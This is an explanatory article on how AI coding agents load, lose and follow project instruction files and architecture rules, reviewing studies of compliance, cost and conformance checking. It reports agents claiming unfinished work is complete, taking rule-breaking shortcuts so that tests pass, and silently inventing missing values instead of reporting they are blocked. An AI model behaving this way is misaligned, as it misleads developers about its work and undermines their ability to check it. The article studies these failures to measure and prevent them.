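# AI coding agents on long software projects: failures to follow architecture and documentation, and how they are measured

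## How a coding agent works on a project that lasts weeks

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and executing commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A developer types a request, and the agent works on it for minutes or hours. The run from the first prompt until the agent stops is called a *session*. A large software project needs many sessions over days or weeks, and the agent is soon extending code it wrote in earlier sessions.

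Projects of that length have rules. A *design document* states what a system should do and how its parts should fit together. An *instruction file*, usually `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, sits in the repository (the version-controlled folder that holds the project) and gives agents the project's rules. The code can drift away from both, and it can fall short in other ways too:

- The agent breaks a rule in the instruction file, for example by using a package manager that the file forbids.
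- The agent breaks an *architecture rule*, a stated limit on structure such as which modules may depend on which.
- *Hardcoding*: the agent writes a fixed value or a special case where the program should compute, look up or configure it.
- *Placeholders*: the agent leaves a stub or a dummy body where the request called for working code.
- *Missing wiring*: the agent builds a component but not the code that connects it to the running program, so the component stays *dead code*, which the program never reaches.
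- The agent reports unfinished work as complete.

An online shop, for example, might run on separate services for orders, billing and shipping. Its design document, `docs/architecture.md`, forbids services from calling each other directly. They must communicate through an event bus, a shared channel on which one service publishes a message such as "order cancelled" and any other service can react to it. On the first day, the developer pastes this document into the prompt. In the third week, a new session has to add refunds to the billing service, and it may not have the rule in its context.

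### The loop

The model only turns text into text. Everything else is the work of the *harness*, the software around the model that supplies its prompt, tools, memory and stopping rules. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven harnesses in their July 2026 releases (for Claude Code they worked from a circulated copy of the source). The smallest, a research baseline named Mini-SWE-Agent, takes roughly 100 lines. Reduced further, and with the stopping rule that most of the larger harnesses use, the loop looks like this:

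```
messages = [harness prompt, task]
loop:
    reply = model(messages)
    add reply to messages
    if reply requests no action: stop
    for each requested action:
        run it and add the result to messages
```

Suppose the task is "refund the customer when an order is cancelled".

1. The harness sends the model its own prompt, the instruction files it has found, and the task.
2. The model replies with an action, a search of the repository for "refund". The harness runs the search and appends the hits.
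3. The model requests `services/billing/refunds.py`, and the harness appends the file's contents.
4. The model requests an edit, and the harness changes the file on disk.
5. The model requests the test command. The harness appends the output: one test fails, because billing has no access to the order total.
6. The model picks its next action in the light of that output. It could have billing subscribe to an `order_cancelled` event that carries the total. It could also import the order service's code and read the total there, which takes one line and makes the test pass.
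7. Eventually the model's reply contains only text, such as "Refunds now work", and the harness stops.

Barbaste and colleagues found that all eleven harnesses search code by matching text and file names, not by similarity of meaning. A search for "refund" will therefore miss a relevant design document that mentions only services and events.

Claude Code, Codex and Mistral Vibe stop when the model ends its turn. Google's Gemini CLI also has a limit of 100 turns, while a harness called Pi has no limit. Two of the eleven harnesses check the work before they stop. Hermes, from Nous Research, blocks a final answer if the turn changed code files and produced no fresh evidence of verification. Aider looks for lint errors and test failures after each edit and sends them back to the model, by default at most three times. In a harness without such a check, a statement like "Refunds now work" is backed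 by a test result only if the model chose to run the tests or the user arranged for something else to run them.

### What the model receives

On each pass through the loop, the agent sends the message list to the model again. The model retains nothing between calls, so the list is its only source of information about the work so far.

The list has to fit into the *context window*, the text that a model can take into account at one time. Its size is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of words. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, in a copy from May 2026, simulates a Claude Code session with a window of 200,000 tokens. The harness's prompt, which the user never sees, comes first and takes up a representative 4,200 tokens. Next come the instruction files, the agent's saved notes from earlier sessions, the names of external tools and short descriptions of packaged procedures, all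 before the user types anything. Prompts, replies, files and command output are then added during the work. According to Anthropic, many of its models supported a window of one million tokens by November 2026.

An agent can also hand a search to a *subagent*, a second run of the model that has a separate context window and returns only a summary. So a subagent may read all of `docs/architecture.md` while the agent editing the billing code gets two sentences about it.

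*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) notes that having access to a file does not mean the model has read it. The shop's design document is on disk in every session, but it is in the context window only when something puts it there, usually an instruction file.

### How instruction files reach the model

For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 agent instruction files from 1,925 public repositories and found architecture instructions in 68.1% of the files whose content they analysed. The median length is 485 words for Claude Code and 335.5 for Codex, and they judge the files to be generally long and hard to read. The files grow through frequent small additions, and deletions are rare.

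Anthropic recommends keeping each instruction file under 200 lines. It says longer files take up context and reduce adherence, though it gives no measurements for this. It suggests moving rules that concern one part of the codebase closer to that part, either into an instruction file in a subdirectory or into a *path-scoped rule*, which loads only when the agent works on files that match a pattern. A shorter file may improve compliance, but the model sees a moved rule only if the harness finds it, and harnesses differ in whether they do.

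| Harness | Loads at the start | Directories below the starting one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, November 2026 (Anthropic) | `CLAUDE.md` from the starting directory and every directory above it; `AGENTS.md` if there is no `CLAUDE.md` | Loads a directory's file once the agent works on another file there |
| Codex, May 2026 (OpenAI) | At most one file per directory, from the project root down to the starting directory | Does not search them |
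| Gemini CLI, July 2026 (Barbaste and colleagues) | `GEMINI.md` files from global, extension and project level, if the user trusts the folder | Adds a subdirectory's file to tool output during the work |

The Codex row follows OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, which describes a chain of files that the harness builds once per run.

In the shop example, the developer has moved the event-bus rule into an `AGENTS.md` in each service's folder to keep the root file short. The third-week session starts in the repository root. Claude Code loads the rule when the agent opens its first billing file with the read tool, by which time the agent may already have planned a direct call. Codex, started from the same root, never loads the rule automatically, though the agent could still find the file in a search and open it. A session started inside `services/billing/` would have had the rule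 from the beginning. If the agent creates a new service for refunds in `services/refunds/`, that folder has no instruction file for either harness to load.

Size limits can also cut off a rule. By default, Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB. It adds them from the root downwards, so it leaves out the files nearest to the work. If an on-demand file exceeds 40,000 characters (in a 200,000-token window), Claude Code gives the model only the beginning, with an instruction to read the rest.

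These details change between versions. A June 2026 copy of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* stated that Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md` and not `AGENTS.md`. A team whose repository held only `AGENTS.md` would then have started every Claude Code session without its own rules, unless someone had set up an import. Version 2.1.277 changed that, and by November Claude Code loaded `AGENTS.md` in the same repository. However, under the default settings, if a developer adds a private `CLAUDE.local.md` for personal preferences, Claude Code stops loading the shared `AGENTS.md`.

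### Compaction

A session of several hours can fill the context window, so harnesses use *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary. In seven of the eleven systems that Barbaste and colleagues studied, a model writes this summary when the session crosses a threshold. Gemini CLI does this at 50% of the model's token limit and keeps the most recent 30% of the history word for word. In the July snapshot, Claude Code waited until the session was within 13,000 tokens of the effective limit. Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back in beside the summary, so the original request stays in the user's own words. OpenCode prescribes headings in the summary for the objective, important details, the state of the work, the next move and relevant files, but not for prohibitions.

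Compaction can also happen before the context window is full. According to Soldani, Claude Code by default compacts a conversation that has passed 200,000 tokens and then sits idle for about an hour, provided the computer stays awake and a few other conditions hold. After a break that long, the agent may be working from a summary of a design discussion instead of the discussion itself.

Anthropic documents what Claude Code restores afterwards. It reloads the root instruction file and the agent's saved notes from disk. It also re-reads up to five files that the agent had read or edited, starting with the most recently modified, and for any file over 5,000 tokens it restores the path without the contents. The rest survives only as far as the summary mentions it. For the event-bus rule, the outcome depends on where the rule was:

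| Where the rule stands | After compaction | In a new session |
|---|---|---|
| Root instruction file | Reloaded from disk | Loaded at the start |
| Instruction file in `services/billing/` | In the summary at best, until the agent next works on a file there | Absent until the agent works on a file there |
| Design document that the agent had opened | Restored if it is among the five files and under the size limit; otherwise a path or a mention in the summary | Absent until the agent opens it |
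| A message in the conversation | In the summary at best | Absent |

Agents read design documents but seldom edit them, so after an afternoon of work, five recently modified source files will usually have pushed `docs/architecture.md` off the list.

A summary can also be accurate and still omit the rule behind a change. For example, "Billing now reacts to `order_cancelled`" correctly describes a change that follows the event bus design, but it leaves out that direct calls are forbidden, which the agent needs to know for later work. A user can add an instruction to the compaction command specifying what the summary must keep, but they have to know in advance which sentence will matter. Automatic compaction selects what to keep without such an instruction.

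### From hours to weeks

Compaction leaves a summary of earlier work within a session, but a new session starts with a fresh context window that doesn't include even that summary. If the developer and agent spent an hour on the first day discussing why the services must stay separate, that conversation is not in the new window.

Developers can reopen an old session, but this may not recover all of it. If the harness had compacted the session, it reopens with only the last summary and whatever came after. The session also runs with the current repository, settings and harness, which Soldani describes as the old conversation in a new environment. Soldani's handbook covered version 2.1.241 of Claude Code on 23 August 2026 and version 2.1.322 on 12 November. During a project that ran through that autumn, Claude Code's rules for loading instructions changed.

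In the third week, an agent can therefore learn about a decision from the first day only from the code, tests and documents in the repository, or from notes that an earlier session saved. Each of these preserves different information about the decision.

An agent can learn a project's practices from its code, but not what the project prohibits. If the existing services all use the bus, an agent that reads them can copy that pattern. But if one direct call slipped through in the second week, the agent can copy that too, because nothing in the code marks it as a mistake.

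Claude Code keeps an *auto memory*, notes that the agent writes for its own later sessions, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the memory's index in each session. In June, Anthropic listed architecture notes among the things this memory saves. By November, it listed architecture among the things the memory skips, because the agent can derive it from the codebase. Skipping it is questionable for the event-bus rule, because the code shows the architecture the project has, while the rule describes the one it is supposed to have, and the rule is needed exactly when the two differ. The notes also stay on one machine, so a session in the cloud or on a colleague's laptop starts without them.

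Other harnesses assign the writing of memory differently. Barbaste and colleagues report that in Codex, a background agent extracts notes from past sessions and consolidates them without asking for approval. Gemini CLI keeps what it extracts from past sessions in an inbox until the user has reviewed it.

Developers can also ask the agent for a *handoff*, a written statement of the goal, the decisions made, the open issues and the next step, which the next session reads first. A handoff can pass on the rule in plain words, but it can also pass on errors. As Soldani points out, the new session inherits the old session's account of what it had verified, so anything that matters needs checking against the code. If the handoff wrongly describes refunds as finished, the next session starts from a false premise.

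Tests are the most reliable way to carry a project's rules from one session to the next. A test that fails whenever one service imports another works even if the agent hasn't read the rule. Its output enters the loop at step 5, in any session and after any number of compactions, as long as somebody or something runs the test.

### Undelivered and unfollowed instructions

Suppose the agent takes the shortcut in the third-week session and makes billing import the order service's code. The refund test passes, and the agent reports success. The developer points to the design document and concludes that the agent ignored it.

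When an agent writes an import that breaks a project rule, there are two possible causes. The instruction was *undelivered* if the rule was not in the context window when the model wrote the import. This happens when the harness did not search the folder containing it, a compaction dropped it, or nothing prompted the agent to open the document. The instruction was *unfollowed* if the rule was in the window and the model wrote the import anyway. Stronger wording, capital letters or a better model may help with an unfollowed instruction, but they do nothing for an undelivered one, which is fixed by moving the rule to a place from which the harness will load it.

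The code alone is not enough to tell which of these happened, but the harness's records can narrow it down. Claude Code's `/context all` command lists the instruction files loaded at launch, and a hook (a command the harness runs automatically at a fixed point) can log each file as it loads. Soldani found that this log omits an `AGENTS.md` loaded in place of a `CLAUDE.md`. Codex's session logs serve the same purpose. Even if a log shows that a file was loaded, its text may no longer have been in the context window after a later compaction.

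Compliance is ambiguous too, because an agent that uses the event bus may be following the rule or copying the neighbouring service without having received the rule. Soldani separates four questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next: whether a file loaded, whether it influenced the agent, whether anything enforced it, and whether the outcome was right.

An agent may not follow instructions even when it receives them. Claude Code passes instruction files to the model as a user message after the harness's prompt, and Anthropic describes them as context, with no guarantee of strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or contradict each other. How often agents follow the rules they receive has to be measured. Anthropic recommends writing any rule that must always hold as a hook, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the model. For the shop, that could be a script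 that runs before each edit and rejects any change in which one service imports another.

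## Whether agents follow the project's written instructions

Measuring how often agents break written rules requires a rule that a program can check and that no agent follows by chance. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) used the rule that the body of every new or modified function must begin with the line `// @tracked`. McMillan's instruction file described this as a requirement of an internal code-audit system. After each session, a script checked whether the body of each function the agent had written or changed began with that line.

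McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions that produced 16,050 functions. In 1,200 of the sessions, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 worked on a small web application template. The others used a larger codebase, the analytics application Umami, or a different Anthropic model, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Each session had one of five tasks, ranging from a single new endpoint to a dashboard with about 15 functions. Agents without an instruction file marked none of the 1,669 functions they wrote, so any marker in the other sessions was a response to the file. In the main set of sessions with a file, Sonnet 4.6 marked about 63% of the functions.

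### The layout of the file

The experiment varied four features of the instruction file that developers commonly worry about:

| Feature | Variants | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Line of the rule in a 250-line file | 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | `CLAUDE.md` alone; plus `AGENTS.md`; plus two nested `CLAUDE.md` files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
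| Contradicting rule in `AGENTS.md` | absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

The contradicting rule allowed comments above functions but never inside them. McMillan imported `AGENTS.md` into `CLAUDE.md` so that Claude Code would load both.

None of these differences is statistically detectable, nor is the effect of any of the three combinations of features that McMillan tested. Failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none, so McMillan also computed *Bayes factors*, which measure how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. These were 0.096 for length and 0.053 for the contradiction, which means the data fit no effect about 10 times better than an effect for length and about 19 times better for the contradiction.

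The results for position and number of files have no such support. McMillan's conclusion that the experiment rules out effects above about six percentage points for these two features looks too strong. Compliance was 6.0 points lower with nested files than with a single file, and a margin of error of 5.9 points would allow a difference of almost 12. The marker rule also stayed in the root file throughout, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a team moves a rule into a subdirectory, as the shop's developer did with the event-bus rule.

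Anthropic advises keeping instruction files under 200 lines. In McMillan's test, agents followed the rule to mark functions at least as often with a 500-line file as with a 25-line one. But McMillan scored only this one conspicuous rule and treated the rest of the file as padding, so agents could still miss more of the other rules in a longer file.

### The task, the codebase and the model

The task affected compliance more than any feature of the file did. Sonnet 4.6 marked 71.3% of functions when it built the analytics dashboard and 45.1% when it refactored a sidebar, although the two tasks involved similar numbers of functions. Compliance was 72.7% on a login integration, and 82.6% and 84.4% on two tasks that needed only about one function each.

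The sidebar task was the only one that mainly asked for changes to existing code. The two tasks being compared also differed in subject, files and code patterns, and McMillan declines to conclude from a single pair that agents forget rules more easily when they edit than when they write from scratch. If they do, one reason may be that agents follow the example of the unmarked functions around them.

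The rate also changed with the codebase and the model, so a team can't assume that any of the measured percentages apply to its own project. With the same instruction file, Sonnet 4.6 marked 67.7% of functions in the template and 56.7% in Umami. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, marked only 54.9% in the template. Opus 4.7 marked 82.0%, but in 18 of its 100 sessions with an instruction file it asked a question and wrote no code. It also required a later version of Claude Code, which used a different thinking mode by default, so the higher rate may not be due to the model.

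Agents followed the marker rule only somewhat more often when they mentioned it. They explicitly acknowledged the rule in 112 of the 1,150 main sessions with an instruction file. In those sessions they marked 72.0% of functions, compared with 62.8% in the sessions where they didn't mention it.

### Compliance over a session

The largest effect that McMillan reports concerns the order in which an agent writes its functions. The *odds* of compliance are the probability that a function has the marker divided by the probability that it does not. On average, each further function in a session had 5.6% lower odds than the one before, which is an odds ratio of 0.944. For an agent that starts at 90% compliance, 15 further functions at that ratio give:

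```
90% compliance:              odds = 0.90 / 0.10   = 9
after 15 further functions:  odds = 9 × 0.944^15  ≈ 3.79
as a share of functions:     3.79 / (1 + 3.79)    ≈ 79%
```

This calculation is only an illustration, because the ratio is an average over tasks with very different results. Using the separate ratio for each of the three larger tasks, the agent would end at about 91% on the login integration (1.005), 82% on the sidebar (0.955) and 36% on the dashboard (0.831).

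Compliance fell over the first few functions, levelled off and rose again towards the end. McMillan attributes the late rise largely to the agents writing more pages and layouts by then, where compliance stayed high throughout. In the dashboard's component files, compliance fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% for functions 16 to 23.

McMillan noticed the trend while inspecting the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs independent replication. Each session also consisted of a single prompt, without the follow-up requests of a real project. The rule is also trivial, since an agent only has to repeat the marker on every function, whereas a rule about which services may call each other seldom applies and takes some judgement to follow.

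In 756 of the 1,150 main sessions with an instruction file, the agent left out at least one marker, and in half of those it did so by the fourth function. The two small tasks had only 82 unmarked functions in total, so at most 82 of the sessions with a breach were on those tasks. The agent therefore broke the rule in at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks, or almost 98%. For the shop's ban on direct calls, the share of sessions without a single breach is more relevant than an average compliance of 60% or 70%, because one import is enough to tie two services together.

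After first failing to mark a function, the agents still marked 55.0% of the functions that followed. The rule was therefore almost certainly still in the context window when they failed to follow it. McMillan recommends hooks that repeat the rule during the session and automatic checks afterwards, but the experiment tested neither.

### Following a rule and completing the task

The marker doesn't affect whether a dashboard works. McMillan also ran the tests for each task and found no detectable link between compliance and the share of tests passed, after controlling for the task. Following the instruction file is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the tests. Studies of whether instruction files "help" have mostly measured test results, cost or time, and their results seem to conflict partly because they measure different things.

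Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured test results. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real issues in popular Python repositories, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had committed an instruction file. Four agents attempted each task: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They worked without an instruction file, with one that an agent had generated, or with the developers' own file where one existed. The averages over the four agents were:

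| Tasks solved | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 48.8% | 48.3% | – |
| New tasks | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither generated instruction files nor developers' own made a significant difference to success compared with no file, but developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. The current version of the study does not support McMillan's summary that instruction files tend to reduce success. Generated files increased cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

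The agents did follow the instruction files, however. They used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task if the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times if it did not. For tools specific to one repository, the figures were 2.5 and less than 0.05. Some of this gap may exist because projects that mention `uv` are probably built around it. But when Gloaguen and colleagues compared the same tasks with and without an instruction file, the agents with a file used more of the repository's own tools, ran more tests, and searched and read more files. When the researchers removed the testing instructions from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks fell by about a fifth, with no detectable change in the number of tasks solved.

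One plausible reason why following the instructions did not lead to more solved tasks is that the tests check whether the software behaves correctly, not whether the agent kept to the project's conventions. If a project requires `uv` and the agent installs a package some other way, the patch can pass the same tests. In the shop, the refund test passes with either a direct import or the event bus, so a benchmark made of such tests would show no benefit from the event-bus rule even if every agent followed it.

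The other reason is that much of the content was redundant. Nearly all the files that GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen generated contained an overview of the codebase, but agents with an instruction file did not reach the relevant code in fewer steps. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the repositories' other documentation, generated files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. A generated file can therefore be useful in a repository with little other documentation.

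*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) is a smaller study that examined the failures themselves. It tested Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17 tasks from three Python repositories, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 of those tasks. The agents worked without project guidance, with the full `AGENTS.md` in the prompt, or with a folder of topic files they could consult. The two agents had 288 scored runs in total. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without guidance and 55.6% with either the full file or the folder. Codex passed 58.8% without guidance, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the folder.

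The experiment was too small for these similar rates to show much on their own. Khatri calculates that it would have detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, and that detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Khatri's inspection of runs that narrowly failed is more informative. In one, the task required the program to refresh a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent knew the relevant rule from the code but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill, not knowledge of the repository. When Khatri reran two near-misses with each kind of guidance, the real `AGENTS.md` never turned a consistent failure into a pass. But nobody wrote these general files with the tasks in mind, so the result does not show whether a file would help if it contained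 a fact that the agent needed and could not infer.

### Why the studies disagree about cost

In a third study, *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instruction files appeared to reduce the agent's run time and output. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex recreated 124 small changes, each of at most 100 lines in at most five files, from ten repositories. With `AGENTS.md` present, median run time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds (28.64%), and median output tokens fell from 2,925 to 2,440 (16.58%).

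The study did not test whether the agents' changes were correct. The researchers inspected 50 of the tasks to make sure the agent had produced more than empty or trivial changes, but a run can also be short because the agent stopped too early. The study therefore shows that agents with an instruction file finished sooner, but not that they needed less time to solve the task.

This still seems to contradict the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found. Khatri suggests that the results differ because Gloaguen and colleagues tested Claude agents while the other study tested Codex agents, and different tasks are difficult for each family. This misreads the study by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which only one of the four agents was Claude Code and two used Codex.

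A better explanation starts with the content of the instructions, because following an instruction can add work or remove it. A request to run the tests adds steps. In one of Khatri's repositories, by contrast, `AGENTS.md` included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the suite 3.67 times per run without guidance, 2.44 times with the file and 1.67 times with the topic files, and its average time fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066 and 2,032. Khatri found this pattern afterwards, in only four or five tasks, and Codex did not get faster. Still, the pattern shows how following an instruction could save time without changing the result.

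The two studies also used different measures. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the full cost of a run, including the text that the agent sends to the model at every step. Lulla and colleagues found that agents with instruction files took less time and produced less output, but the median total number of tokens hardly changed. They used only small tasks and selected files that described the project as a whole, its architecture and its conventions.

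These differences don't fully resolve the disagreement. With an instruction file, GPT-5.2 spent 14% to 22% more tokens on reasoning in one study, while the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex produced fewer output tokens in the other. Neither study shows whether the files or the tasks account for these results.

### Missing facts and distant facts

Agents need more from a project's documents than rules. An edit to one file has to agree with facts in others, such as the name of an event or the format of a configuration value. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, call the shortfall *coherence debt*. The model can have a required fact in its context window, or it can know the fact from training. The coherence debt of an edit *e* is the number of required facts for which neither is true:

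$$D(e) = |C(e) \setminus (R \cup K)|$$

Here *C(e)* is the set of facts the edit requires, *R* is the set of facts in the context window, and *K* is the set the model learned in training. Suppose the shop's refund code requires four facts: the name of the cancellation event, the field that holds the order total, the syntax of a popular messaging library, and that the shop stores amounts in cents. The agent has read the first two and learned the third in training, but the fourth is in neither *R* nor *K*. The debt is therefore 1, and the agent may refund a hundred times the correct amount by treating cents as whole units of currency.

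The paper mainly claims that the availability of a fact determines the outcome and its distance from the edit does not. Its experiments cover seven models and five harnesses, but no single experiment covers them all, and the evidence about availability is broader than the evidence about distance.

To test the effect of making information available to models, the researchers invented four software libraries and asked models to migrate code from one version to the next, with 12 requirements per migration. With neither the migration rules nor the source code, models from seven families met none of the requirements in 154 attempts. With both in the prompt, models from five families met at least nine requirements in 299 of 300 attempts, and all 12 in 213.

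They also built tasks from eight independent groups of files, each of which depended on a secret number, and removed some of the numbers. Four tests covered each group:

| Numbers removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, out of 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

The table shows that agents failed, as expected, when they lacked a number they could not guess, but still completed the groups whose numbers were present. In a related test of five combinations of model and harness, some used over ten times as many tokens as others, yet each lost almost exactly the share of the work whose facts were missing.

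Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether the distance between a required number and the instruction that used it affected results. They put the number in the prompt, followed it with irrelevant text, and placed the instruction at the end. Sonnet, working with tools, solved every task with up to 128,000 characters in between. Two smaller open models, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Qwen3-Coder-30B, solved every task without tools with up to 200,000 characters in between. Without the number, the three models together solved two of 296 tasks.

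This is good evidence against a large effect of distance on a simple lookup, but it doesn't support the claim in general:

- The test covered three model families and two harnesses.
- Every model with the number scored 100%, so the test could not detect a small loss. A harder version, which required arithmetic, brought Qwen down to between 8% and 19%. It showed no trend with distance, but such low scores leave little room for one.
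- At roughly four characters per token, 200,000 characters are about 50,000 tokens, a quarter of a 200,000-token context window.
- Nothing left the context window, whereas compaction in a long project can remove a fact altogether.

The test also used a fact the agent needed to complete the task. An agent that needs a number to finish its work has to go back and look for it, but it can complete the refund without recalling the prohibition on direct calls.

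In another experiment, closer to that situation, the researchers stated 16 engineering rules once in a document and then issued up to 96 unrelated tasks, one at a time. In seven trials, the agent followed every rule in every task without rereading the document, as the session grew to about 140,000 tokens.

This contrasts with the decline that McMillan found within sessions of a few dozen functions at most. The sessions here were much longer than McMillan's, so distance alone is unlikely to explain that decline. McMillan's agents wrote all their functions in response to one request, while the other agents received a new request each time, which may have prompted them to apply the rules again. Nobody tested this explanation, and seven trials are few compared with McMillan's 1,150 sessions. Together, the results suggest that an agent can keep following a rule through a long session, but that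 having the rule in its context window doesn't ensure that it will.

If a required fact is missing, the agent may not say so. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed all the required facts, how often agents reported that they could not proceed depended heavily on the model:

| Model and harness | Trials in which the agent reported being blocked |
|---|---|
| Opus, Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
| Fable, Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
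| Sonnet, Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Haiku, Claude Code | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5, Codex | 0 of 8 |
| GLM-5.2, opencode | 0 of 6 |

In most of the other trials, the agent went ahead with invented values, and in three trials Haiku created the missing file itself. The agents in these trials could see that a file they needed was missing. An agent that was never given the event-bus rule has no sign that anything is missing, so even a model that usually reports being blocked may write the direct call without comment.

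Logs of what an agent read aren't a reliable way to detect the gap either. Researchers scored agents on how many of a file's neighbours they had read before editing it. On 122 runs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues, the score predicted success no better than chance, possibly because the models already knew these popular repositories from training and needed to read less.

### Documents that mislead

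An agent can follow an instruction and still produce the wrong result because the document is out of date. Developers rarely delete anything from instruction files, so a rule can remain there long after the code has changed.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested what agents do when the document and the code disagree. They wrote an engineering standard that contradicted the existing code on points such as whether to store money as whole cents or as decimal fractions. In all 39 trials, with four combinations of model and harness, the agents followed the document on every contested point, even when it required the worse practice and the code showed the better one. In those cases, they stored money as decimal fractions, which can cause rounding errors, and recorded times without a time zone.

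A further experiment compared a correct standard, no standard and a stale one. Ten trials of each gave 3,385 decisions in total:

| What the agent had | Decisions made the better way |
|---|---|
| Standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No standard, only code that showed the better way | 33% |
| Standard that asked for the worse way | 0% |

The middle row shows that even when all the existing code followed the better practice, agents adopted it only a third of the time. Teams that expect agents to learn their conventions from the code therefore have reason to doubt that they will. The result also weakens Anthropic's reason for leaving architecture out of Claude Code's auto memory.

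The perfect scores in the other two rows may overstate how much a document influences an agent in ordinary work. In an early version of the condition without a standard, the task texts still told the agent to reread the standard, so the tasks with a standard apparently pointed to it each time. The shop's agent gets no such reminder when it adds refunds. The experiment also did not establish whether the agent followed the written standard because of its authority or for another reason, such as the order in which it read the two sources.

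Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. This holds for the file they tested, which was wrong on every contested point, but most real files are probably only partly wrong. If agents follow every line, as they did here, and a share *s* of the lines is outdated, they make 1 − *s* of the decisions correctly with the file and 33% without it, so the file helps until about two thirds of its lines are outdated. The percentages come from ten particular coding conventions and will differ elsewhere, and one wrong line about payments can outweigh ten correct ones about naming. Still, when only a few lines are outdated, correcting them is better than deleting the file.

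As an instruction file grows, its length seems to matter less than its accuracy. Gloaguen and colleagues tested developers' files of up to about 2,000 words and found no clear relation between length and either success or cost. McMillan found no clear relation between length and compliance in files of up to 500 lines. In a small exploratory test by Mohammadi and colleagues, irrelevant text in separate documents did not reduce success. Claude Code completed two of three runs and Codex completed all three. When the files the agents had to edit contained irrelevant code, Claude Code completed one of six runs and Codex two of six. Agents can skip separate documents but not the root instruction file, so the result for separate documents may not apply to that file.

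Suppose the shop's team drops the event bus in the fifth week and lets services call each other directly, but forgets to update `docs/architecture.md` and the root instruction file. An agent that starts work in the sixth week finds a written ban on direct calls and a codebase full of them. In the third week, the same mismatch would have meant that the code had drifted from the design, but now the documents are wrong. The agent can't tell from the repository which to trust. If it behaves like the agents in these experiments, it will follow the documents and start restoring the event bus.

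## Whether the code keeps to the specified architecture

A script could check McMillan's marker rule one function at a time, but an architecture rule is about how files relate to each other. The shop's refund code can be correct on every line and still break the event-bus rule if it imports from the order service.

Code *conforms* to an architecture if the architecture allows all of its dependencies. Let *E* be the set of dependencies in the code and *A* the set of allowed ones, each written as a pair (from, to). The violations are the pairs in *E* that are missing from *A*, and the code conforms when there are none:

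$$V = E \setminus A$$

### Comparing imports with the rules

Conformance checkers find *E* mainly by reading import statements. A minimal checker for the shop assigns each file to a service by its folder, does the same for each file it imports, and looks up the resulting pair in the list of allowed ones:

```
allowed = {("orders", "bus"), ("billing", "bus"), ("shipping", "bus")}

for file in source_files:
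    for target in project_imports(file):
        pair = (service_of(file), service_of(target))
        if pair[0] != pair[1] and pair not in allowed:
            report(file, target)
```

Before the third week, the code contains only the three allowed pairs. The agent's shortcut adds the pair ("billing", "orders"), and the checker reports the file and the import that created it. A design can also require a dependency. If shipping has to react to cancelled orders, the pair ("shipping", "bus") must exist, and a checker can report if it is missing.

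Imports don't reveal every dependency. Billing could depend on the order service without importing its code, by sending it a web request or reading its database table. Checkers also miss some ordinary imports. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) tested 184 dependency rules from the instruction files of 115 open-source projects. They inspected 40 of the rules that their checker had passed and found violations of five.

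### Rules that need judgement

A checker needs precise rules, but instruction files consist of ordinary sentences. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to turn those sentences into checks. For architecture, the tool separates *deterministic* rules, which a program can check, from *semantic* rules, which require judgement about the purpose of the code.

Sharma illustrates both with the instruction file of VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The file describes a layered architecture that runs from `base`, the foundation, to `workbench`, the main application. In a layered architecture, each layer may use the layers below it but not those above. An agent might put a general function for cleaning up file paths in `workbench` because the first code to call it is there. If code in a lower layer later needs the function, it has to import upwards, and a program can find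 that import in the dependency graph.

The same file forbids changing another component by writing to its storage keys, the names under which it saves its settings. An automatic check would have to determine which component each key belongs to and why the code writes to it. ContextCov gives such rules to a language model together with the code. If the model finds a violation, ContextCov issues a warning but doesn't block the change.

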